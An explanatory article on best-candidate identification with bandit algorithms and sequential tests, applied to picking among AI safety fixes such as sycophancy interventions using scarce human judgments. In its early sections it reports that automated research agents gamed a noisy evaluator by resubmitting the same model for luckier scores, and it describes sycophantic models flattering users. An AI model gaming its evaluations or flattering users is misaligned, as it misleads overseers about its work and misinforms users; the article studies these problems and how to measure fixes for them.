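# How to choose among many AI safety interventions with few, noisy judgments

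## What is the problem, and why do judgments run out?

Best-candidate identification is the statistical problem of finding the best of several options when each observation is noisy and takes time or money. Statisticians have studied it since the 1950s as "ranking and identification" (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014, *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*). Machine learning researchers treat it as part of the theory of multi-armed bandits, a model of repeated choice that dates from a 1933 paper on medical trials and is named after slot machines. In AI safety, the problem arises when a developer has several ways of making a model behave better and must pay people to judge which of them works.

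Suppose a developer has 16 possible fixes for a language model's sycophancy and enough money for 1,600 human judgments. A sycophantic model agrees with users' mistaken claims, praises weak work and gives up correct answers when someone pushes back. Each fix is a candidate, or an "arm" in the bandit literature. Some candidates are system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Others change the training data, or steer the model by adjusting its internal activations as it writes. A judgment is one paid, noisy verdict on one output or on two outputs side by side. If the developer divides the judgments equally, each candidate gets 100.

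A candidate intervention can take as little work as writing a few paragraphs of text. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) wrote a system prompt instructing GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy above agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. They had a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers to factual questions. The model's final accuracy was 81.9% with the prompt and 59.6% without it.

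### How candidates came to outnumber judgments

Researchers used to spend their own time proposing a fix, running the experiment and checking the result. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study in which AI agents did most of this work. In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, one failure at a time.

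Four agents first survey the literature. Five others, the "automated alignment researchers", then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, picks a method, and describes it in a short paper before there are any results. A monitor, also a Claude model, reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behavior of a stronger model. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scores the result on three to five benchmarks for that failure.

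On each benchmark the score is the share of the headroom that the method closes, (s − b)/(1 − b), where b is the untrained model's result, s is the trained model's and 1 is perfect. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that leaves even one benchmark where it was scores zero. The evaluator also disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues report these totals for the main runs:

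| Failure | Behavior in question | Methods proposed | Headroom closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | stating, under pressure, what the model privately knows to be false | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | following an instruction hidden in the data it processes | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complying with a harmful request in disguise | 152 | 67% |
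| Social bias | letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | revealing personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | making claims that a source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answering confidently without signaling what it does not know | 188 | 39% |
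| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's stated belief | 221 | 26% |

The top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the headroom over several runs, compared with an average of 20% for proposals by six experienced safety researchers. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and no chance to test and revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents' lead on deception shrinks to 20% when compared with the best single human proposal.

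Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour in computing charges, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, excluding GPUs, and in the deception run they proposed 163 methods. Suppose a developer wanted 100 human judgments of each method, at three minutes per judgment. That would take 815 hours and cost about $16,300 at the $20 an hour that Naveed and Fain offered their participants, or about 17 times the cost of generating the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of an earlier experiment of the same kind, had already suggested that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them.

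### When only a person can tell

Chen and colleagues avoided that expense by choosing failures that public benchmarks already measure. Some check answers against a rule and others have a language model grade the text, but in both cases another score costs little. The scores were still noisy enough that some agents tried to exploit the noise. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier result.

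*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) separates "crisp" research tasks, where people can verify success and experts agree, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one. The difficult tasks are those where human judgment is systematically flawed. Telling support from flattery in a reply to an anxious user is plausibly one of them.

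When the score depends on human judgment, a developer can't cheaply repeat the measurement. Nobody knows what approval rate a perfectly honest assistant would earn, so there is also no known optimum to compare the score with. The errors in the scores may also stop being random. Bowkis and colleagues expect that when agents are trained for human approval, the mistakes that remain will mainly be those reviewers are least likely to catch.

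### What counts as success

Let μᵢ be the true quality of candidate i, the average verdict it would receive over infinitely many judgments on randomly drawn prompts. The gap of candidate i is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, where μ* is the quality of the best candidate. When judges choose between two outputs, a candidate has no average verdict of its own. Instead, each pair of candidates has a win probability, the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers one candidate's output to the other's on a randomly drawn prompt. The gap between the two is the win probability minus one half.

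Kaufmann and colleagues describe the two standard ways to state the task. Under a fixed budget, the developer sets the number of judgments in advance and tries to minimize the chance of choosing the wrong candidate. The developer with 1,600 judgments is in this position. Under fixed confidence, the developer sets the permitted chance of a wrong choice, δ (delta), and tries to reach it with as few judgments as possible on average. For example, a developer who must be 95% sure before shipping a fix, and can keep collecting judgments until then, has δ = 0.05.

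Some wrong choices are worse than others. If the best fix satisfies judges 80% of the time, a developer who picks one that satisfies them 77% of the time has chosen wrongly but lost little. Simple regret measures this loss as the gap between the best candidate's rate and the chosen candidate's, here 0.03.

The classical bandit problem has a different aim, which is to maximize the total reward over all trials. This is equivalent to minimizing cumulative regret, which is the gap of the candidate tried in each trial, summed over all trials. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain the difference with two examples. In a trial for a severe disease, the test patients are also the people to be cured, so each poor treatment does harm. When a cosmetics firm compares formulas for a cream, testing ends before sales begin, and only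 the formula it sells matters. Paying judges to read sample outputs is like testing the cream, because a bad reply costs the developer as much to judge as a good one. A live experiment on the product's own users is closer to the disease trial.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the two aims conflict when there are three or more candidates with pass-or-fail outcomes, all with different success rates below 1. If a strategy keeps its cumulative regret within a constant times some function ε(n) of the number of trials n, then for some ordering of the candidates its expected simple regret is at least (Δ/2)·exp(−D·ε(n)), where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant. Good reward-earning algorithms keep ε(n) to the logarithm of n because they rarely return to candidates that look poor. Their simple regret can therefore fall no faster than a power of n, while under equal division it falls exponentially.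 The theorem describes large n, and the paper's simulations show that reward-earning strategies can still have lower simple regret with few or moderately many trials.

The developer doesn't need a good estimate of every candidate. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) treats that goal as a separate problem. Estimating one pass rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 judgments by the standard bound for averages, or about 11,800 for 16 candidates. Many of those judgments would go to fixes that plainly fail.

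### How far 100 judgments go

Suppose each verdict is a number between 0 and 1, and the developer collects n independent judgments of each of two candidates whose true qualities differ by Δ. The worse one comes out level or ahead only if the difference between the two averages misses its expected value by at least Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result on averages of bounded quantities, limits how often this happens. Bubeck and colleagues apply it to the 2n verdicts together and obtain

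P(wrong order) ≤ exp(−2(nΔ)²/2n) = exp(−nΔ²).

For this to be at most δ, n must be at least ln(1/δ)/Δ². At δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 3.0. With 16 candidates, the best one must beat 15 others. The simplest safe correction splits δ equally across those 15 comparisons, which raises the numerator to 5.7.

| Gap | Judgments of each, two candidates | Judgments of each, 16 candidates | Bound on misordering a pair after 100 each |
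|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 34 | 64 | 0.0001 |
| 0.20 | 75 | 143 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 571 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 1,199 | 2,282 | 0.78 |

Halving the gap between candidates quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it. With 100 judgments per candidate, the bound lets us certify a difference between two candidates only if it exceeds about 0.17. We can certify a winner among 16 only if every rival trails by about 0.24. Certifying a lead of 0.1 over every rival would take about 9,100 judgments divided equally among the candidates, nearly six times the budget.

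These guarantees cover the worst case, and results are usually better. If two candidates have pass rates near one half that differ by 0.1, the normal approximation gives about an 8% chance of ranking them in the wrong order after 100 judgments each, compared with the bound's 37%. For a difference of 0.05, the chance is still about 24%. The calculation also assumes that judgments are independent, so it doesn't apply to a hundred judgments of the same five outputs, which reveal much more about those outputs than about the candidate.

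Small gaps are common near the top of a long list. For two of the ten failures they studied, Chen and colleagues ran 100 simulated conversations with each of several methods from different points on the leaderboard. A model graded the conversations from 1 to 10 for bad behavior. On deception, the winning method scored 5.65 and a method near the median scored 5.42, each with a margin of about 0.6, so the winner did no better. If the true difference were the observed 0.23, or 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound would require about 4,600 conversations with each method to establish which was safer.

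### What a judgment looks like, and what repetition cannot repair

These calculations use numerical verdicts, but people seldom supply measurements. A judge may mark a reply as pass or fail, which gives 1 or 0 directly. A judge may instead rate it from 1 to 5. If these ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1, the bound holds for their average, though that average may not be meaningful. Or a judge may compare two replies and pick the better one, perhaps with the option of declaring a tie.

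Coarse scales also produce ties. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took pairs of replies in which a person had already preferred one, and had a language model grade how much each reply agreed with the user on a seven-point scale. Both replies received the same grade in 40% to 70% of the comparisons, depending on the dataset.

All these forms of judgment carry random noise, because another judge, or the same judge on another prompt, would have answered differently. Averaging n judgments shrinks the typical error from noise in proportion to 1/√n, but it does not reduce systematic bias. Overrating every candidate by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, but favoring some candidates over others can reverse it. If the better candidate leads by Δ in true quality but judges favor its rival by a larger amount b, the average judgments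 converge on the wrong order. The probability of choosing the wrong candidate is then at least 1 − exp(−n(b − Δ)²), which approaches 1 as the developer collects more judgments.

Judgments of sycophancy are prone to this bias because raters may enjoy sycophantic replies. In the study by Naveed and Fain, users who discussed policy questions with the more accurate assistant rated it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the unmodified model. The difference in satisfaction is 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the bound, about 113 ratings of each model would be enough to certify the unmodified model as the winner. The study measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, and the accurate assistant's tone may have put people off, so the result does not prove that users prefer error to truth.

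Other experiments also found that people favor sycophantic answers. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated them about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen system gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say that it understood them best.

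The size of the bias depends on who judges and what they are told to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three collections of human preferences. For each, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to an open website vote for the reply they like, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a project that recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. A developer can therefore reduce some of the bias by choosing judges and wording the question carefully.

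OpenAI encountered this problem with an update to GPT-4o. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tested the update on a small share of its users, collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and side-by-side preferences. The users liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. Running a larger test with the same users and the same questions would have produced the same result with less statistical uncertainty.

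## How should a fixed number of judgments be divided among the candidates?

Under equal division, each of the developer's 16 fixes receives 100 judgments, even one that failed 20 of its first 25. An adaptive rule uses the early verdicts to decide which fixes receive the later judgments. To compare such rules, suppose for now that every judgment is a number from 0 to 1 and that only each fix's average matters, as with pass-or-fail verdicts from unbiased judges.

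How much a developer gains by adapting depends on how the candidates' true qualities are spread. For example, suppose the best candidate in each of two fields of 16 passes 60% of the time. In the spread-out field, one other candidate passes 50% of the time and the remaining fourteen pass 30%. In the crowded field, all fifteen other candidates pass 50%.

### Dropping the weakest candidates

Uniform allocation divides n judgments equally among K candidates and picks the one with the highest average. It has nothing to tune, and all the judges can work at once. Its error probability falls roughly as exp(−cnΔ²/K), where Δ is the gap in true quality between the best two candidates and c is a constant. Its weakness is that every candidate receives as many judgments as the closest comparison needs, so the number of judgments required grows in proportion to K.

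Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced an alternative in 2010 called successive rejects. It divides the budget into K − 1 phases. Within a phase it judges all surviving candidates equally often, and at the end it drops the one with the lowest average. By the end of phase k, each survivor has received

nₖ = (n − K) / (L·(K + 1 − k)) judgments, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

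K + 1 − k is the number of candidates remaining, and the total number of judgments each of them has received grows in inverse proportion to it. With 16 candidates and 1,600 judgments, L is 2.88. The rule drops one candidate when each has received 35 judgments, another when each remaining candidate has received 37, and so on until the last two have 275 each.

Sequential halving, from Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, makes fewer and larger cuts. It splits the budget equally over log₂K rounds, divides each round's share equally among the survivors, and drops the worse half. For the developer, this means four rounds of 400 judgments:

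| Round | Candidates judged | New judgments of each | Running total for each | Standard error of a pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 25 | 25 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 75 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 175 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 375 | 0.026 |

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an average. For a candidate with a pass rate near one half and n judgments, it is 0.5/√n, or 0.05 under uniform allocation. The standard error of the difference between two separately judged candidates is √2 times larger. A true lead of 0.1 is therefore 1.4 standard errors of the difference under uniform allocation, and 2.7 between the finalists of sequential halving.

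The second figure assumes the developer keeps the verdicts from earlier rounds. Karnin and colleagues analyzed a version that ranks the candidates on the current round's verdicts alone, which simplifies the proof. In that version, the last decision uses 200 judgments of each finalist, and the lead is 2.0 standard errors.

Successive rejects and sequential halving both suit a search over prompts. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) tests them as ways of choosing which rewrites to keep in a system that rewrites prompts automatically.

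### How hard is the choice?

The usual measure of hardness adds up the cost of telling each candidate from the best one, which is on the order of 1/Δ²:

H = Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ²,

where the best candidate also contributes a term, with its lead over the runner-up as its gap. H is 356 in the spread-out field and 1,600 in the crowded one. Uniform allocation pays for the closest comparison sixteen times over, so the corresponding figure for it is 16/0.1² = 1,600 in both fields. An ideal rule could thus save a great deal in the spread-out field, where fourteen of the candidates are cheap to rule out.

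Audibert and colleagues also use a second measure, H₂, the largest value of i/Δ₍ᵢ₎², where Δ₍ᵢ₎ is the gap of the i-th best candidate. It never exceeds H and is never smaller than H/ln(2K). It is 200 in the spread-out field and 1,600 in the crowded one. The error bounds for the two elimination rules are

successive rejects: P(error) ≤ (K(K − 1)/2)·exp(−(n − K)/(L·H₂)),

sequential halving: P(error) ≤ 3·log₂K·exp(−n/(8·H₂·log₂K)).

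The chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially as the budget grows, and a field twice as hard needs about twice the budget for the same chance of error. The factors L and log₂K, which grow slowly with the number of candidates, appear because the gaps aren't known beforehand. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) shows that any rule must incur a factor of this order in at least one field.

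These bounds are too loose to plan a budget with. At 1,600 judgments both exceed 1 even in the spread-out field, so they guarantee nothing. The developer would need about 4,500 judgments with successive rejects, or 35,000 with sequential halving, to bring the bound down to 5% there. Hoeffding's inequality gives uniform allocation the same guarantee at 4,800. The theorems show how the number of judgments needed grows with the field, but a developer choosing between rules at a particular budget has to calculate or simulate the error.

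*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2025) measured hardness (H) in real collections of candidates, leaving out the best candidate's own term. For 154 language models answering AlpacaEval's general instructions, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, H was 966. GPT-4 Turbo was also a candidate and the clear winner, and without it H rose to 4,462. For 205 prompts given to a single model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, H was 107,445.

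Safety interventions on one model probably resemble the 205 prompts more than the 154 models, because they leave most of the model's behavior unchanged. Zhou and colleagues found that uniform sampling had to score at least 90% of the candidate-question pairs in some collections to find the best candidate reliably. Their adaptive methods needed 5% to 15% of the usual resources, partly because they predicted uncollected scores.

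### Judging the leader and its closest rival

Elimination rules never return to a candidate they have dropped. LUCB, which Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari, Auer and Stone introduced in 2012, keeps every candidate available. After a few judgments of each, it repeats three steps:

1. Find the leader, the candidate with the highest average so far.
2. Give each other candidate an optimistic score, its average plus a margin that shrinks as its judgments accumulate. The one with the highest score is the challenger.
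3. Judge the leader and the challenger once each, and update the averages.

The challenger need not have the second-highest average. Suppose the margin is 1/√m after m judgments. A candidate that passed 60% of 50 outputs has an optimistic score of 0.74, while one that passed 56% of about 10 has a score near 0.88. LUCB judges the candidate with fewer judgments because it could still be the best. Under fixed confidence, judging ends once the leader's pessimistic score exceeds the challenger's optimistic one. Stopping rules of this kind need care. The expected number of judgments is at most on the order of H·ln(H/δ).

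A related rule, UCB-E, always judges the single candidate with the highest optimistic score. Audibert and colleagues prove a strong error bound for it, but the bound holds only if the developer sets the margin according to H, which nobody knows in advance. They doubt that estimating H as judgments come in would generally work. If the estimate is too high, the margin is too small, and a good candidate with unlucky early verdicts may never be judged again.

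How few judgments could any rule get by with? Kaufmann and colleagues proved a general lower bound for fixed confidence. When the verdicts are normally distributed with variance σ², it becomes

expected number of judgments ≥ 2σ²·H·ln(1/(2.4δ)).

The bound holds for any rule whose chance of error is at most δ whatever the candidates' true qualities are. Such a rule must collect enough evidence to distinguish the true qualities from similar ones under which another candidate would be best. Each rival requires its own evidence, so the required judgments add up. With δ = 0.05 and σ² = 1/4, which is about right for pass rates near one half, the minimum number of judgments is roughly H.

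Garivier and Kaufmann's *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) sharpened this bound and derived a rule from it. Let w_b be the share of judgments that goes to the best candidate and wᵢ the share that goes to rival i. For normal verdicts, the evidence that an average judgment contributes against rival i is

(w_b·wᵢ/(w_b + wᵢ))·Δᵢ²/(2σ²).

The best shares make the smallest of these quantities as large as possible, so that no rival remains a weak point. At δ = 0.05, the minimum expected number of judgments is 2.65 divided by that smallest quantity. For the two fields, with σ² = 1/4, the results are:

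| | Spread-out field | Crowded field |
|---|---|---|
| Share for the best candidate | 36% | 21% |
| Share for each close rival | 35% | 5% |
| Share for each weak rival | 2% | none in this field |
| Minimum with the best shares | about 750 | about 3,150 |
| Minimum with equal shares | about 4,240 | about 4,240 |

The ideal shares depend on the true qualities, which the developer is trying to discover. After each verdict, Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop rule therefore computes the shares that would be ideal if the current averages were correct, and assigns the next judgment to the candidate furthest below its share. It also assigns an occasional judgment to any neglected candidate, so that a few unlucky early verdicts cannot distort the shares permanently. As δ approaches zero, the number of judgments the rule needs approaches the theoretical minimum. At an ordinary δ such as 0.05, it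 may need considerably more.

According to the table, 1,600 judgments may be enough for a 95% guarantee in the spread-out field, but in the crowded field any rule with that guarantee needs more than 1,600 on average.

Operations researchers call this problem "ranking and selection" and usually study it with runs of a computer simulation in place of human judgments. Robert Bechhofer's 1954 procedure gives every option the same number of samples, fixed in advance and large enough to find the best option with a chosen probability whenever it leads by at least a chosen margin. Optimal computing budget allocation, which Chun-Hung Chen, Jianwu Lin, Enver Yücesan and Stephen Chick described in 2000, gives each rival a share proportional to (σᵢ/Δᵢ)², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of its judgments and Δᵢ is its gap from the best candidate. In the spread-out field, with equal noise, the close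 rival gets nine times as many judgments as a weak one. The best candidate gets slightly more than the close rival because it is compared with every rival.

### When equal shares do nearly as well

An early cut can remove the best candidate. In the crowded field, the best fix passes 12 or fewer of its first 25 outputs about 15% of the time. If it passes exactly 12, each of its fifteen rivals has an even chance of passing 13 or more, so there is an even chance that at least eight of them do. The best fix then finishes ninth or lower, and sequential halving drops it. Over all possible scores, the chance of losing it in the first round is about 17% by the normal approximation.

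The same method can approximate the complete error rates. These figures assume that each round uses only its own verdicts and that the developer judges different candidates on different prompts. In the two-batch plan, the developer judges all sixteen candidates 50 times each, then the best four 200 times each.

| Plan for 1,600 judgments | Wrong choice, spread-out field | Wrong choice, crowded field |
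|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 8% | 40% |
| Two batches | 2% | 29% |
| Sequential halving, four rounds | 2% | 30% |

Adaptive plans cut the error by about three quarters in the spread-out field and by a quarter in the crowded one. If the developer keeps the verdicts from earlier rounds, sequential halving's error in the spread-out field falls below 1%. When all the rivals are equally close to the leader, there are no obvious failures that could be judged less often, so even the ideal division reduces the minimum number of judgments by only 26%, mainly by judging the leader more often.

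But choosing the wrong one of several nearly equal candidates may do little harm. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022) proved a bound on the expected simple regret of sequential halving, which is how much worse the chosen candidate is than the best one, on average. With K candidates and n judgments, it is at most on the order of √(K/n), up to logarithmic factors, however small the gaps between candidates are.

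Experiments with human ratings suggest a similarly modest benefit. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) replayed 37 machine translation competitions held from 2023 to 2025. Competitions had an average of 15 systems and 570 passages, and people had already scored every system on every passage. The study revealed these scores gradually and compared each rule's ranking with the ranking from all the scores, using a correlation that gives most weight to the top places. Averaged over different budgets, the correlation was 0.924 for uniform allocation and 0.949 for successive rejects.

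A simpler rule did slightly better, at 0.951. It picks the next system at random, with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. An "oracle" that was given the true ranking and planned one judgment ahead also reached 0.951. The adaptive rules therefore achieved nearly all of the possible improvement over uniform allocation, but that improvement was small.

With only two candidates, successive rejects is the same as uniform allocation, because it doesn't drop a candidate until the budget is spent. *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* (Wang, Ariu and Proutiere, 2023) proves that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no rule for dividing the judgments does at least as well as uniform allocation for every pair of pass rates and better for some pair. The theorem compares how fast the error probability shrinks as the fixed budget grows, so it doesn't rule out improvements at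 small budgets.

A slightly unequal split would be best for most pairs of pass rates, but which split is best depends on the unknown rates. Wang and colleagues show that a rule that never does worse than uniform allocation must divide its judgments almost equally when the two rates are nearly the same. They also show that such a rule cannot improve on uniform allocation for other pairs, because the evidence it collects must also rule out these near ties.

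They also found that successive rejects can do worse than uniform allocation with three candidates. When the pass rates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, successive rejects needs about 1% more judgments to reach the same small error probability. The difference is tiny, but it shows that dropping weak candidates doesn't always help.

An exception is when one candidate's ratings vary more, because its average then needs more judgments to become equally precise. For two candidates with normally distributed verdicts and known standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, Kaufmann and colleagues showed that the judgments should be divided in the ratio σ₁ to σ₂. Kato, Ariu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimal Best Arm Identification in Two-Armed Bandits with a Fixed Budget* that a rule can estimate the standard deviations as it goes and still be optimal when the number of judgments is large and the gap between the candidates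 is small. The gain is usually limited. If the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.2, a two-to-one split gives a variance of the difference 10% lower than an equal split does.

### When judgments arrive in batches

LUCB and Track-and-Stop choose the next candidate after every verdict or two. That is practical when a program gives the verdicts, but a developer who recruits people to judge usually sends out hundreds of outputs at once and waits for the results. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) notes that larger batches can save time in automatic evaluation too, but the selection rule then adapts less often.

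A few batches may be enough. In the two example fields, two batches gave almost the same error rates as four. The two-batch plan cuts candidates only once, but it does so after 50 judgments of each, while sequential halving makes its first cut after 25. The extra judgments before the cut make up for the smaller number of cuts.

In theory, too, the first few rounds save the most comparisons. *PAC Top-k Identification under SST in Limited Rounds* (2022) studies judges who compare candidates in pairs and sometimes choose the worse one. If the judges must make all their comparisons in one round, finding the best of K candidates takes on the order of K² comparisons. Two rounds reduce this to about K^(4/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and four rounds to about K·ln K. Ignoring constants and those factors, 1,000 candidates would take 1,000,000 comparisons in one round, 10,000 in two and about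 7,000 in four. The possible savings are much smaller with 16 candidates.

Zouhar and colleagues also warn that when judges work in rounds, they may become stricter as the outputs they see improve. A developer can reduce the effect of this drift by ranking candidates only on verdicts from the same round, since all the remaining candidates are then held to the same standard. LUCB is more vulnerable to the drift because it compares averages of verdicts that judges may have given at different times.

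### Judging every candidate on the same prompts

The developer can also make each judgment more informative by giving every candidate the same prompts. Some prompts tempt almost any model into flattery and others tempt almost none. If two candidates answer different prompts, one may win because it got the easier set. If Xᵢ and Xⱼ are their verdicts on a shared prompt, the difference between their averages over n prompts has variance

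Var(X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ) = (σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2·Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ))/n.

If two candidates tend to succeed on the same prompts, judging both on a shared set of prompts reduces the variance of the difference between their scores without changing its expected value. This is because the covariance of their scores is positive with shared prompts and zero with separate random prompts.

Suppose one fix passes on 60% of prompts, another passes on 50%, and both pass on 45%. The covariance is 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. With n judgments of each fix, the variance of the difference between their measured pass rates is (0.24 + 0.25)/n = 0.49/n on separate prompts. Using the same prompts for both subtracts twice the covariance, which leaves 0.19/n. With 100 judgments of each fix, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is about 8% on separate prompts and about 1% on shared prompts. The developer would need 2.6 times as many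 judgments to get the same precision from separate prompts.

Pairing removes only the variation that the candidates share. If most of the noise comes from erratic judges, the covariance is small, so pairing helps little. Pairing also doesn't make the estimate of a single candidate's pass rate more precise.

An adaptive rule that ignores the order of the prompts can do worse than uniform allocation. When Zouhar and colleagues presented the easiest passages first, the score of successive rejects fell from 0.949 to 0.749, while uniform allocation scored 0.873. The leading systems were also judged on harder passages, which lowered their averages relative to those of systems dropped early. The researchers corrected for this by modelling each score as the sum of the system's quality, the passage's difficulty and random noise. Using this model to fill in the missing scores raised successive rejects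 to 0.912. A developer can avoid most of the problem by putting the prompts in random order and giving all the remaining candidates in a round the same prompts.

Synchronized Successive Rejects builds this precaution into the elimination rule. The method, from *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026), still drops candidates one at a time, but it tests all the surviving models on the same questions and compares their paired results. It has no settings to tune, and its error guarantee improves as the models' answers become more similar. It should therefore suit variants of one model, which differ little in performance but tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts.

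Lyu and colleagues found that Synchronized Successive Rejects had a lower average error rate across 15 standard benchmarks than every method they compared it with. They report that it can reduce the evaluation needed to find the best model by a factor of three. A third-party listing of their results gives an average accuracy of 83.5% in identifying the best model with 8% of the full evaluation budget. These experiments used benchmark scores, so they don't show how much of the reduction would remain with noisier human verdicts.

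Very large numbers of candidates remain difficult for elimination rules. Xie and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations of model and prompt on each subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 10% of the full evaluation budget. On a subject with 100 questions, that allows ten judgments per candidate, and ordinary successive rejects would make its first cut after judging each candidate only twice. Their method starts with a prior estimate of quality, so a lucky or unlucky start affects its estimates less. At small budgets it chose better candidates than Synchronized Successive Rejects and the other rules without such a prior. However, the stronger version of the method took its prior from average scores in the same data used for the test, so a developer without such data would probably see a smaller advantage.

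Candidates can share random numbers as well as prompts. Language models choose each word partly at random, and in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026) made the models they compared use the same random numbers. When models are compared by average score, this changes only the variance of the estimated difference. But a win probability also depends on which two outputs are compared, so sharing random numbers can change the probability itself, and it did change the win rates that Benz and colleagues measured on prompts from Chatbot Arena. A developer who asks judges to choose between outputs must decide whether to pair outputs at random or pair those generated with the same random numbers, because the two designs measure different quantities.

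## When can judging stop without spoiling the error guarantee?

A developer who sees the verdicts come in will want to stop as soon as one fix is clearly ahead. But an ordinary significance test limits false alarms to 5% only if the developer checks once, after a number of judgments chosen in advance. If the developer checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result, a lucky streak at any check is enough to produce a false winner.

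Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969. Suppose two fixes are equally good and judges compare them in batches of equal size. After each batch, the developer runs a two-sided test at the 5% level on all the verdicts so far.

| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of declaring a false winner | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% |

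If the developer never stops looking, the chance reaches 100%, because random fluctuations eventually exceed any fixed multiple of the standard error.

Checking results repeatedly can raise the error rate even after correcting for the number of candidates. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and examined the ranking 200 times. Standard 95% intervals for the models' ranks were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used to build them. With a single planned look, the figure was below 4%. Zhou, Ye and colleagues note in *CELEUS* that existing methods for evaluating language models often check repeatedly in this way, updating an interval until it is narrow enough.

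One remedy is to decide in advance when to test the results. Under a rule that Stuart Pocock published in 1977, a developer who recruits judges in five equal batches can test after each batch and stop if the p-value is below 0.016. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. The rule doesn't cover a sixth batch added because the fifth looked promising.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s that allows a look after every observation, originally for quality control in factories. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, for example that judges prefer a new fix to the old one 50% of the time or 70% of the time. It tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdicts so far under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first. A win multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a loss multiplies it by 0.3/0.5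 = 0.6. The developer accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio falls to B and the second if it rises to A, where

B = β/(1 − α) and A = (1 − β)/α.

Here α is the permitted chance of concluding 70% when the truth is 50%, and β is the permitted chance of the opposite mistake. The formulas are approximate because the ratio usually jumps slightly past a threshold.

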